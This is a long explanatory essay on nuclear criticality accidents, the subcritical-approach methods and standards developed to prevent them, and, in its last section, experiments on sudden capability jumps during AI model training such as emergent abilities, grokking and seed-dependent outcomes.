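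In February 1971, three months before the accident with the sagging plate, a team at the Kurchatov Institute was comparing iron and beryllium as reflectors for a reactor core. In their first arrangement of the fuel, they measured an increase in reactivity of only 0.8 per cent when they changed from iron to beryllium. They then rearranged the fuel and did the calculation only for iron, because the supervisor assumed that beryllium would again make little difference. This time, beryllium raised reactivity by about 10 per cent. The outermost fuel rods now contained no neutron absorber, which may be why the reflector next to them had a much larger effect.

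The supervisor believed the core was far from critical. The next morning he started pumping in water without waiting for the control operator or the supervising physicist, and without a neutron source in place to give early warning. He was standing by the tank, talking to a visiting scientist, when they saw a blue glow on the ceiling. They ran out, but the pump kept going. The core went critical, boiled off water and refilled about 50 times before someone cut the electricity at the substation. Each man received about 1,500 rem to the feet.

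A laboratory can also build the rule into its equipment and still fail to enforce it. Sarov, a closed weapons laboratory then called Arzamas-16, had two assembly machines in one building, and experimenters were supposed to test each assembly on the first before using the second. In March 1963 the chief of the second machine and an engineer skipped the test. Two days later they tried to adjust the lift with the plutonium assembly still in place, and accidentally closed it. The detectors that should have triggered the scram were not running. The two men received about 370 and 550 rem, and both survived.

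In 1967, 1968 and February 1971, experienced people changed part of a familiar assembly and expected a small effect. For the second Kurchatov arrangement, they had a good measurement of the same change, but it came from a different setting. The rule would have required a new measurement each time.

### Working alone and working together

The record of the two-person rule includes two accidents at Sarov, 44 years apart, in which a lone experimenter got a dimension wrong.

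On 9 April 1953, an operator was working alone at lunchtime while most of the team of about ten was out. He was supposed to fit steel stops that would hold the halves of a plutonium assembly 10 millimetres apart, but he fitted 5-millimetre stops. When he closed the assembly by remote control from the next room, it produced about 10¹⁶ fissions and part of the plutonium melted. He received about 1 rad when he went in with his supervisor two hours later. A colleague checking the stops could have prevented the accident. The investigators also criticised the machine, which could protect only against slow changes, and the laboratory dismantled it.

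The other experimenter, A. N. Zakharov, died. *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 2001) reports that he had carried out several hundred critical experiments. On 17 June 1997 he was repeating one from 1972. He was alone in the experimental hall, although the rules required a supervisor there, and he had not completed the paperwork. The assembly was a uranium core inside nested copper shells. When he copied the outer diameter of the copper from the old logbook, he wrote 265 millimetres instead of 205.

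Zakharov built the lower half with far too much copper. As he went to place the first upper shell, it slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto the core, and the assembly went past prompt critical. The scram lowered the table, but the whole assembly went down with it, and the chain reaction continued for six and a half days, until a team took the assembly apart with a vacuum gripper on a remote-controlled crane. His chest dosimeter recorded about 4,500 rad from neutrons and 350 rad from gamma rays. He died less than three days after the accident.

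Other people had already missed his copying error. Klein (1998), in *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16*, reprints a list of 30 old experiments that eight Sarov scientists, including Zakharov, had sent to Los Alamos in May for possible inclusion in an international handbook. The list gives the wrong diameter, 265 millimetres. Two Los Alamos scientists reviewed the list and accepted the experiment with this error, among others, six days before the accident.

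The entry listed a multiplication of 131 with the halves 2 millimetres apart, which corresponds to a k of about 0.99. A colleague of Klein's later calculated a k of about 1.09 for the same dimensions with the halves fully closed. Anyone who had done this calculation earlier would have seen that the numbers in the entry could not all be right. But the reviewers were choosing historical data for a handbook and had no particular reason to check the entry as a plan for new work.

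Early explanations of an accident can get basic details wrong. Klein wrote before the Russian authorities had released their findings and had to rely partly on press reports. He concluded that Zakharov had not put a neutron source in the core, but McLaughlin and colleagues report that there was one at its centre.

A supervisor in the hall might have questioned the diameter or insisted on more measurements as the assembly grew, but he would also have been close enough to receive a dose. The IAEA pointed out that an organisation can't be certain people will follow its procedures. It recommended effective engineering controls wherever serious accidents could occur, and asked laboratories to consider automating work with critical assemblies.

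Of the ten people who died after 1946, only two were alone with the assembly: Zakharov and a technician in Buenos Aires, who rearranged reactor fuel in 1983 without first draining the water, although the rules required him to drain it. The other eight were working with other people. They were the man at Vinca, the two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, two of the four people in the room at the Kurchatov Institute, and the whole three-man crew of SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho that exploded in 1961 when someone pulled its central control rod too far out by hand.

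Having colleagues present sometimes helped cause an accident. At Chalk River in Canada, around 1950, a technician was pumping heavy water into a reactor while two physicists worked on top of it. As a precaution, the pump stopped every ten seconds or so unless he pressed a button. When one of the physicists asked for a tool, the technician wedged the button with a chip of wood, took the tool up and stayed to help. The water kept rising until the reactor went critical with all three men on top of it.

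At Mol in Belgium in 1965, an operator gave a technician a written order to insert one absorbing rod into a reactor and then take out another. The safety rules required the tank to be emptied before anyone handled such rods, but the order did not mention this. The technician took out the one rod before inserting the other. He survived but lost a foot.

The two-person rule may still have prevented accidents, because accident reports don't cover mistakes that a colleague caught in time. But in the reported accidents, the second person was often a subordinate carrying out an order, or shared the experimenter's mistaken belief that the assembly was safe.

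### Distance, yield and dose

The number of fissions measures the size of a burst but is a poor guide to how much harm the burst did.

| Accident | Fissions | Where the nearest person was | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, May 1946 (Slotin) | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Holding the reflector | 2,100 rem, died |
| Sarov, 1963 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Adjusting the machine | 550 rem, survived |
| Los Alamos, August 1945 (Daghlian) | 10¹⁶ | Stacking the reflector | 510 rem, died |
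| Sarov, 1953 | 10¹⁶ | In the next room | 1.6 rad, on entering later |
| Los Alamos, 1952 (Jemima) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | In a remote control room | None |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | Half a metre away | 2,000–4,000 rem, died |
| Los Alamos, 1951 (scram) | 10¹⁷ | In a remote control room | None |
| Livermore, 1963 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | Outside a shielded vault | 0.12 rem |

The Jemima accident produced five times as many fissions as the accident that killed Slotin and about 1.5 times as many as the one that killed Daghlian, but nobody received any radiation. The Livermore accident produced more than a hundred times as many fissions as Slotin's, and the largest dose was roughly what a person receives from natural sources in a few months.

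The same pattern holds across the whole list. People were beside the assembly or reactor in 12 of the 34 accidents after 1946, and all ten deaths occurred in those 12. The highest dose that McLaughlin and colleagues quantify in the other 22 is 1.6 rad, which the supervisor at Sarov received in 1953 when he went in to inspect the damage.

Another accident fits the pattern, although McLaughlin and colleagues class it as a processing-plant accident. *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* (Vargo, 1999) describes how Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, set up a facility to measure critical amounts of uranium solution after two earlier accidents there. On 2 January 1958, four workers finished an experiment and unbolted the tank to drain it faster. Three of them tipped it by hand. The solution changed shape, their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, and it went critical.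 All three died within a week. The fourth, who was three metres away, survived with radiation sickness and damaged eyesight.

Radiation from a small source spreads out as it travels, so the dose falls with the square of the distance. At a quarter of a mile it is about 640,000 times lower than at half a metre, even without counting absorption by the air. Geer, Koontz and colleagues concluded in *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* that distance, with some shielding, would protect staff from an accident of 10¹⁹ fissions. That is about eighty times the largest accidental burst at the site between 1947 and 1997, from Lady Godiva in 1957. Distance also protects staff whatever causes the accident, so nobody has to foresee the cause. It worked when the cause was an arithmetic error and when it was a scram that pushed two pieces of uranium together.

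The reports give much less evidence about which rules made accidents rarer. Los Alamos introduced remote control along with its other new rules, so a change in its accident rate could be due to any of them. McLaughlin and colleagues face the same problem with processing plants, where the accident rate fell about tenfold after the mid-1960s. They credit safer vessel shapes, specialist staff, more attention from managers, and the first published data and standards, all of which arrived within about a decade.

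Remote control may have made some accidents more likely, because it allowed laboratories to accept risks they could not have justified with people in the room. Experimenters resumed work the day after the Oak Ridge accident of 1961. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission noted that the laboratory had been built to withstand such events, which could not be considered "entirely unexpected" there.

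## Theory and standards for staying below critical

Workers in fuel plants and plutonium workshops handle fissile material within arm's reach, usually without the distance or concrete shielding that protected the crews of remotely operated experiments. They have to keep k below 1 at all times. Experimenters can measure how close an assembly is to critical as they build it, and analysts can calculate k beforehand. Both methods can give misleading results, and much of criticality safety consists of precautions against their errors.

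### The inverse multiplication plot

Suppose a neutron source inside an assembly releases S neutrons in each generation. In the simplest model, those neutrons produce kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after that, and so on. At any moment the assembly contains fresh source neutrons and the descendants of all the earlier ones:

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k)

Dividing by S gives the multiplication, M = 1/(1 − k), so 1/M is 1 − k. If each addition of material raises k by the same amount, a plot of 1/M against the amount of material is a straight line that reaches zero at the critical amount.

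Experimenters don't need to know how strong the source is or what share of the neutrons their detector catches, because both cancel out when they divide the count rate from the first loading by the count rate from a later one. In the course that Harms ran at Sandia, trainees measure this ratio with fuel rods in a tank. The staff load some rods while the tank is dry, clear the room, fill the tank with water, raise the control rod to make the assembly as reactive as possible, and count neutrons. Before anyone goes back in, they drain the tank, lower the control rod and drop the safety rods.

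Neutrons arrive at random, so a reading of N counts has an uncertainty of about √N, or about 2 per cent for 2,500 counts. The count also takes longer to settle after each change when the system is close to critical. To check that the rate is steady, Harms has his trainees look at the last ten readings. If it is, six or seven of the error bars should touch the mean, and a line fitted through the readings should be nearly flat. The crew at Hanford in 1951 waited 15 seconds, which is too short to make this check.

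Two loadings, L₁ and L₂, with inverse count rates I₁ and I₂, give a prediction of the critical loading:

L_critical = L₂ + (L₂ − L₁) × I₂/(I₁ − I₂)

Harms works through an example in round numbers.

| Fuel rods | Count rate | Inverse count rate | Predicted critical load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 664 | 1,000 | 1.0 | |
| 836 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,008 |
| 922 | 3,333 | 0.3 | 1,051 |
| 987 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,117 |

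His rule is to go halfway to the predicted critical load at each step. With 836 rods in place and a prediction of 1,008, the next load is 922, and the one after that is 987. The steps shrink as the assembly nears critical, and each one stays below critical unless the true remaining distance is less than half the predicted one.

Jemima, a stack of uranium plates at Los Alamos, had an accident in 1952 after the crew added an eleventh plate. Suppose, using invented readings, that 1/M was 0.20 with nine plates and 0.08 with ten. The tenth plate lowered 1/M by 0.12, so at the same rate about two-thirds of another plate would bring it to zero, and the stack would go critical at about 10.7 plates. An eleventh plate would take it past that point. Even if both readings were wrong by 10 per cent in the directions that raise the prediction most, it would rise only to 10.96 plates. Under the halfway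 rule, the crew could have added at most a third of a plate.

### When the line curves

Real assemblies seldom give a straight line. The predictions in Harms's table rise from 1,008 to 1,117 because the curve flattens as it falls. A line through two early points is too steep and reaches zero too soon, so the experimenter makes the inconvenient but safe error of thinking the assembly is closer to critical than it is.

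Bare spheres behave this way when the experimenter plots 1/M against mass. In Monahan's teaching example, the first 25 kilograms of uranium-235 raise k from zero to 0.8, and the next 25 raise it only to 1.0. A straight line through the first two points gives a critical mass of 31 kilograms instead of the true 50. If the same two points are plotted against radius, the line gives a critical radius of 8.55 centimetres, close to the true 8.61. Experimenters plotted against radius for this reason when they measured the critical size of the sphere that became Lady Godiva.

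The dangerous curve stays high at first and then drops steeply. A badly placed detector can produce it. If most of the neutrons it counts come straight from the source, the additional neutrons from fission hardly change the total until multiplication is already large. Suppose four-fifths of the initial count comes directly from the source, and k rises in proportion to the material added.

| Material, as a share of the critical amount | Inverse count rate | Predicted critical amount |
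|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | |
| 50% | 0.83 | 300% |
| 75% | 0.63 | 150% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 110% |

The predictions converge on the true critical amount, but they overestimate it along the way. An experimenter with 75 per cent of the critical amount who obeyed the halfway rule could therefore go to 112 per cent. The usual defence is to place several detectors out of direct view of the source and plot a separate line for each. If the lines give different predictions, at least one is misleading.

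Curvature matters less near the end of an approach. Harms gives k as about 0.98 for the Sandia core with 1,320 rods and 0.99 with 1,388. A line through those two points predicts that the core will go critical with 1,456 rods, and the actual number is about 1,460.

A plot is also valid only for the change that produced it. After the specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 put a polyethylene ball inside their core in 1968, they needed a new plot that started from a low multiplication.

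### Margins set by calculation

A plant has too many vessels and pipes for anyone to test each one by bringing it close to critical, so analysts calculate k by computer. Many of their programs simulate large numbers of neutrons, with random numbers determining what happens to each. Analysts check a program against benchmark experiments, in which physicists brought a well-described assembly to critical, so the true k was 1. In a lecture that Schlesser reprints, Paxton describes some that a team from Oak Ridge ran at Los Alamos in early 1946, using stacks of uranium compound and plastic. Four decades later, a program called KENO calculated a k of 0.999 for one of the stacks.

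A program's average error over many benchmarks is its bias. Analysts allow for the bias, for the uncertainty in it, and for the uncertainty of the new calculation. They then add an administrative margin for whatever they have failed to think of. A design passes if

calculated k + its uncertainty ≤ 1 − bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin

In another invented example, a program calculates an average k of 0.985 for experiments that were exactly critical, so it has a bias of 0.015 on the dangerous side. Subtracting the bias, its uncertainty of 0.010 and an administrative margin of 0.05 from 1 leaves a limit of 0.925. A tank with a calculated k of 0.91 ± 0.01 passes, and one with 0.93 ± 0.01 fails. If the program had overestimated k instead, analysts would normally not have raised the limit to compensate.

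The administrative margin is a convention, commonly 0.05. The mass limits in the American storage standard keep k at or below 0.95, according to the guide that Schlesser reprints. In a paper in the same collection, Thomas McLaughlin of Los Alamos expected a typical storage array to keep k at or below about 0.9 even after any credible mishap.

Earlier accidents suggest how large a change in k a margin of 0.05 can cover. The water that seeped between the uranium blocks at Los Alamos in June 1945 probably raised k by 0.02 to 0.04, which is within the margin. The beryllium reflector at the Kurchatov Institute in February 1971 added about 0.10, twice the margin. The margin therefore covers modest errors and small surprises, but analysts still have to identify the large ones and calculate k for each.

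The same margin in k can also correspond to very different physical changes. McLaughlin considered a store of enriched uranium with a k of 0.9. Taking it just past prompt critical would require adding 37 per cent to the mass of every item, shrinking the whole array to about half its volume, or increasing the number of items by 262 to 377 per cent. If the store were already exactly critical, 3 per cent more mass in each item would be enough. Nobody makes the larger changes by accident in a well-run store. In a wide, shallow tank of solution, however, a slosh can change k within a second.

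Validation works best with many similar benchmark experiments. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS-8 Nuclear Criticality Safety Standards*, a web page on the state of each standard, reports that a group calculating new limits for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel found too few experiments in one range of neutron energies. For a system in that range, the analyst has to extrapolate the bias from experiments outside it.

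### Handling material by hand

People work next to stored material with a k as high as 0.95, which corresponds to a multiplication of 20, so the calculation has to allow for the neutrons their bodies reflect. In an early series of experiments, physicists stacked cubes of uranium-235 by hand in the hole of a doughnut-shaped tank of water, which stood in for the people who would later stand around the stack. They kept every stack at or below a chosen multiplication, a limit they described as arbitrary.

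Experimenters still stack material by hand in some critical experiments. Lab Manager's *'Criticality' Experiments Enhance Nuclear Safety, Security, and Effectiveness* describes a recent experiment, designed at Livermore, in which they stacked plutonium plates by hand on an aluminium tray. They planned to add material over several hours until the assembly barely reached critical. At Sandia, people also place fuel rods by hand, but only while the tank is dry. If they add too many, the core will go critical as the water rises, when the room is empty.

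Whether hands-on work is acceptable therefore depends on the assembly's k while people are beside it, and on what might raise it before they leave.

### The double contingency principle

The condition Los Alamos set for work without remote control after Slotin's death was a forerunner of the double contingency principle. Under this principle, designers should allow enough of a safety margin that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. For example, a tank might be too narrow for a chain reaction and also hold a solution too dilute for one. An accident would then require both a wider tank and a stronger solution.

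Most of the protection comes from the two failures being independent. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and they are unrelated, both will happen in the same year about once in a million years. If a single mistake can cause both, the chance is back to one in a thousand.

In September 1999, three workers at the JCO fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, removed their main protection against a criticality accident when they put uranium solution in a precipitation tank 45 centimetres wide instead of the tall, narrow columns meant for storing it. The columns would have kept all 45 litres far below critical, according to McLaughlin and colleagues, but the tap under them was only ten centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill bottles. The limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch did not help, because the workers poured one batch after another into the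 same tank. The tank went critical while they were pouring the seventh batch. The chain reaction lasted about 20 hours, and two of the three workers died.

A control can also fail gradually. At a fuel plant in Novosibirsk in 1997, two flat tanks went critical with about 17 kilograms of uranium-235 in them, although the design calculations had given a minimum critical mass of more than 100 kilograms. Over many years the tanks had bulged from 100 millimetres thick to as much as 132, and a crust of uranium had built up inside. Each change was unlikely, but the two did not have to happen at the same time, because nobody was checking for them and so they persisted. They may not have been independent either, since most of the crust lay where the tanks had bulged.

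Harms's course includes smaller lapses of the same kind. A chilled-water system was supposed to hold no more than four litres, so that a leak could not add much moderator. A supervisor was required to confirm the volume before use but did not, because other systems in the building had always met the limit. In another case, workers noticed that the water level in a system of limited volume kept falling, and they topped it up every day from an unlimited supply. The leak and the refilling together defeated the limit, and nobody involved thought anything unusual was happening.

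Los Alamos tried to estimate the probability of such chains of events around 1989, when outside specialists assessed a plutonium process that used acid to leach ash. Their leading scenario multiplied eleven factors, including a 3 per cent chance that someone added material too fast and a 5 per cent chance that plutonium in a well under the glovebox went unnoticed. The product was two accidents in ten million years, and the total for the process was slightly under one in a million years. McLaughlin, whose account Schlesser reprints, doubted that the method was worth repeating. It had found no weakness that the ordinary review had missed, and he feared that very small numbers would make people complacent. He also pointed to one past accident that investigators could not explain even after they had found the vessel in which it happened, so nobody could have calculated its probability beforehand.

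### What the standards require

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the main American standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves them. Their use is voluntary, though the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed many of them in its own guides. A "shall" in the text marks a requirement and a "should" marks a recommendation. There are 18 in the ANS-8 series, which covers work outside reactors, and a separate one for critical experiments. These are the editions that matter most here:

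| Standard | Subject | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ANS-8.1 | Operations with fissionable material | 2014, reaffirmed 2023 |
| ANS-8.3 | Criticality alarms | 2022 |
| ANS-8.7 | Storage | 2022 |
| ANS-8.19 | Management and administration | 2014, reaffirmed 2024 |
| ANS-8.20 | Training | 2025 |
| ANS-8.24 | Validation of calculations | 2017, reaffirmed 2023 |
| ANS-1 | Critical experiments | 2000, reaffirmed 2024 |

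ANS-8.1, the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Material Outside Reactors* (2014), is the general standard for plants. It contains limits for single pieces of simple shape and requires users to validate any method they use to calculate k. It states the double contingency principle as a recommendation (a "should"). The standard excludes critical experiments, which are meant to approach or reach the criticality that plants must avoid.

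Plants now seem to rely on calculation much more than on the inverse multiplication plot. A separate standard, ANS-8.6, covers subcritical measurements of material in place. When its working group asked current users for comments, nobody replied. The American Nuclear Society intends to withdraw the standard on its tenth anniversary.

The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) accepts a higher chance of an accidental burst than would be tolerable in a power reactor. Its foreword explains that experimenters often cannot fix control settings in advance, because the experiment is meant to find them, and that they need freedom to rearrange the assembly often. The extra risk is acceptable because the assembly is operated remotely behind shielding and has not built up the large stock of radioactive fission products found in a working reactor.

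In exchange, the standard imposes requirements on management and equipment. Managers must assign responsibility for safety to one clear chain of command and give it matching authority. Someone independent must review each new programme of experiments before it starts. Every assembly needs at least two safety devices that act automatically at a set radiation level and that an operator can also trigger by hand. They must remove reactivity faster than any anticipated operation can add it, and they must work even if the control system fails. At least two detectors must each be able to start a scram alone, and a loss of power to a safety device must also cause a scram.

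In May 2026, a user asked whether each of the two safety devices had to make the assembly subcritical by a full dollar on its own. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirmed that each device did. If the devices could shut the assembly down only by acting together, they would offer no protection when one stuck.

For uranium-235, a dollar is about an eighth of the usual administrative margin in a plant. The dollar is the least that a scram must achieve after something goes wrong in a remotely operated assembly, whereas the plant's margin has to prevent a chain reaction from starting beside a worker.

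Standards change slowly. The training standard dated from 1991. Its committee split seven to seven on a new draft in 2022 and later approved a draft. The newest standard in the series, on measuring fissile material without taking samples, took 13 years to complete.

### The 22 process accidents

Process accidents are unintended chain reactions that happen while people are making, purifying or recovering fissile material. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 of them between 1953 and 1999: 13 in the Soviet Union and Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) counts nine deaths and at least 36 other people with significant exposures. Those who died were within about a metre of the material.

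All but one of the accidents involved solutions or wet mixtures. These have low critical masses, and they can leak, settle and flow into vessels of the wrong shape. None of the accidents happened in storage or transport, where the material mostly stays in place.

All 22 accidents had more than one cause. Human decisions were the main causes, and equipment failure played a minor part or none. Two accidents followed directly from mistakes in reading sample results over the telephone. In another, a supervisor improvised to bring a process back within its limits before his managers found out, and a worker died. McLaughlin and colleagues trace some responsibility in every case to supervisors, senior managers or regulators. At a recovery plant at Wood River Junction in Rhode Island, the regulator had not visited in the 131 days between start-up and the accident.

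They attribute none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst, and existing knowledge could explain all of them. When they made rough reconstructions of 21 of the accidents, 18 agreed well with the known conditions for criticality, and they could account for most of the discrepancy in the other three.

The accident record is weaker evidence for the analysts. Many of the accidents date from before managers assigned specialists to help the operators, so those cases may have involved no careful calculation. Analysts can validate their programs against benchmarks, but they have no comparable test for a list of things that might go wrong. At Novosibirsk, the calculation may have been correct for two tanks 100 millimetres thick, but by 1997 the plant no longer had such tanks. At JCO, the licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible, and the company had installed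 no criticality alarm system.

### How far the rules explain the fall in accidents

Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one process accident a year. After the mid-1960s, the rate fell to about one every ten years. The Soviet Union and Russia matched that rate, with three accidents from 1966 to 1999, while the United States had only one, in Idaho in 1978. There were six worldwide in that period. About 26 years after the 1999 Tokai-mura accident, Bowen surveyed the record in *Domestic and International Consensus Standards for Nuclear Criticality Safety* and knew of no later accidents worldwide.

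The fall is too large to be due to chance. If American plants had kept having accidents at the 1958 to 1964 rate, they would have had roughly 35 more by the end of the century, instead of one. But the number of accidents alone does not measure the risk per amount of material handled. Most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when managers put output first and plants were growing quickly, so some of the decline may have come from less hurried production.

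Bowen states that the consensus standards lowered the accident rate. The timing fits, since the first American standard appeared in 1964, the year of the last accident in the early American series. But his paper was also meant to win support for work on standards, and written guidance was not new in 1964. The first edition of the American *Nuclear Safety Guide* came out in 1957, before any of the seven American process accidents, and six of them followed within seven years. Good written advice was evidently not enough while plants still had unsuitable vessels and few specialists to apply it.

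The Soviet record gives more support to changes in equipment. Before their first accident in 1953, Soviet plants had chosen nearly all their vessels for output, and the shapes they used could go critical. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95 per cent of these vessels with ones of safer shape, which was expensive and reduced production. A narrow vessel protects workers even if they have misheard a concentration over the telephone or never read the procedure. But the plants were also writing rules and appointing specialists during those years, so the improvement in safety was not due to the new vessels alone.

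In his 1992 paper, McLaughlin, himself a member of the criticality staff at Los Alamos, attributed the decline in accidents to the specialist staff that American organisations set up after the accidents of 1958 to 1964. He warned managers to think hard before changing how those staff worked. At that time he knew of only eight process accidents, seven American and one British. The Soviet accidents that came to light later followed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that some peculiarity of American plants caused the decline.

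The most plausible explanation is that the measures depended on one another. Specialists identified the dangerous vessels, managers paid to replace them, and standards spread the limits and practices to plants that had not yet had an accident. At Tokai-mura the written rules achieved little because three workers bypassed them to avoid using awkward equipment.

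## Controlled experiments on sudden capability changes in training

Nuclear engineers could explain every known process accident with physics they already had, but AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model will acquire a skill, so they have to find out by experiment. In experiments since 2022, researchers have trained thousands of mostly small models and found that, for some skills, a small change in the training setup, or just a different random seed, can make a large difference to what a model can do.

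### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

During pretraining, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues pointed out that scores on some tests instead stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise abruptly. They called the skills these tests measure emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

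Suppose that a correct answer is 30 tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p³⁰. Here are five invented models of increasing size:

| Model | Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.00002% |
| B | 70% | 0.002% |
| C | 80% | 0.1% |
| D | 90% | 4% |
| E | 99% | 74% |

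Models A, B and C would probably all score zero on a test of 100 questions. Between D and E, the score rises by 70 points, although accuracy per token rises by only nine. An AI researcher can plot accuracy per token to see such a jump coming, just as nuclear experimenters plot 1/M instead of M.

A better metric gives more warning of an ability, but it doesn't make the ability less real. If an attack on a computer takes 30 correct steps in a row, model D succeeds in about one of every 24 attempts and model E in three of every four.

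The choice of metric does not explain every jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that, by Schaeffer's own count, 8 per cent of the most jump-like tasks in a large collection of tests remained emergent.

### Induction heads and grokking

Some abrupt changes are visible inside the model. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. When these heads form, the model becomes sharply better at picking up patterns from its input text.

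*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of change in Pythia, a family of open language models. It used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task gave the model a sequence of numbers followed by the start of the same sequence, which it had to continue. The probability it assigned to the right number stayed very low for a time, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring did not create the jump. For most of the 143,000 training steps, however, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the jump may have been more gradual than it looks.

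The researchers then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. With those patterns, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could, so it had evidently lacked little besides attention to the right tokens.

Grokking is another kind of delayed change. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. As *ILDR* (2026) describes it, a network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then abruptly starts getting the new ones right, sometimes thousands of steps later. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this from the jumps they studied, in which the training loss drops suddenly. In grokking, the training loss has already levelled off, so it gives no warning of the change.

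The choice of metric also affects how sudden a change looks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking often looks much less striking in a plot of loss than in a plot of accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, although *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions recent work that found grokking in large-scale pretraining, with different abilities appearing at different times.

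### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Researchers usually train one model of each size, which makes it hard to tell the effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low, with few in between.

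As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at one particular size. Suppose the chance of success is 10 per cent for a small model, 50 per cent for a medium one and 90 per cent for a large one. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see the small one fail and the large one succeed, and may conclude that the skill requires a certain size. In the experiment, some runs succeeded well below the size at which most did. There was still a minimum depth, because single-layer networks never learned the skill at any width.

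Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. They scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, and still found the two groups.

They also used Qwen2.5, an existing language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. Guessing also scores 25 per cent, so the low group had mainly failed to learn how to answer in the required form, a much simpler skill than knowing the answers. A version of the model three times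 as large showed no split at the 10 per cent mixture.

The distribution of general training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. A developer who monitored only the loss would probably have missed the split.

In another experiment, the training data were consistent with two grammatical rules for turning statements into questions. Most six-layer models learned the correct English rule and scored 100 per cent on a test where the two rules gave different answers, while some learned the other rule and scored zero.

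Evidence from larger models is thin and mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs, identical except for the seed, that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. One run scored 56.2 on logic problems and another 35.6, and scores varied more between seeds than with any change the team made to the data or recipe. But the weaker run left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the stronger one. Some of the gap may therefore come from failing to state answers in the expected form, and better elicitation could close that part.

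In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning on programming gave almost the same result every time. With three seeds each, the scores of 32-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. The 7-billion-parameter models varied by 0.7 to 1 point.

Size seems to make models more consistent across random seeds in general. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions drifted apart early in training, and only the larger models' predictions later moved closer together again.

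### Abrupt gains in reinforcement learning

The way reinforcement learning works can produce sudden gains. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. If a strategy occasionally succeeds, training makes the model use it more often, which leads to more successes and more reinforcement. This growth resembles a chain reaction, but it stops once the model succeeds every time.

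Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this process in models of about 10 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 9 million simple puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five. In 5 per cent of cases, however, the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

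0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 0.57

and the model should reach for the hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player making this switch, and then applied reinforcement learning.

There were nine such puzzles, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch to the alternative tool in any puzzle, 53 learned to switch in all nine, and only 19 learned to switch in some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool in one puzzle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching in that puzzle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool and applied it even where switching had never been rewarded.

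The researchers could predict these take-offs before training by calculating how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and won. The chance of a take-off was 10% when they expected about 10 such groups, 50% when they expected about 35, and 90% when they expected about 80.

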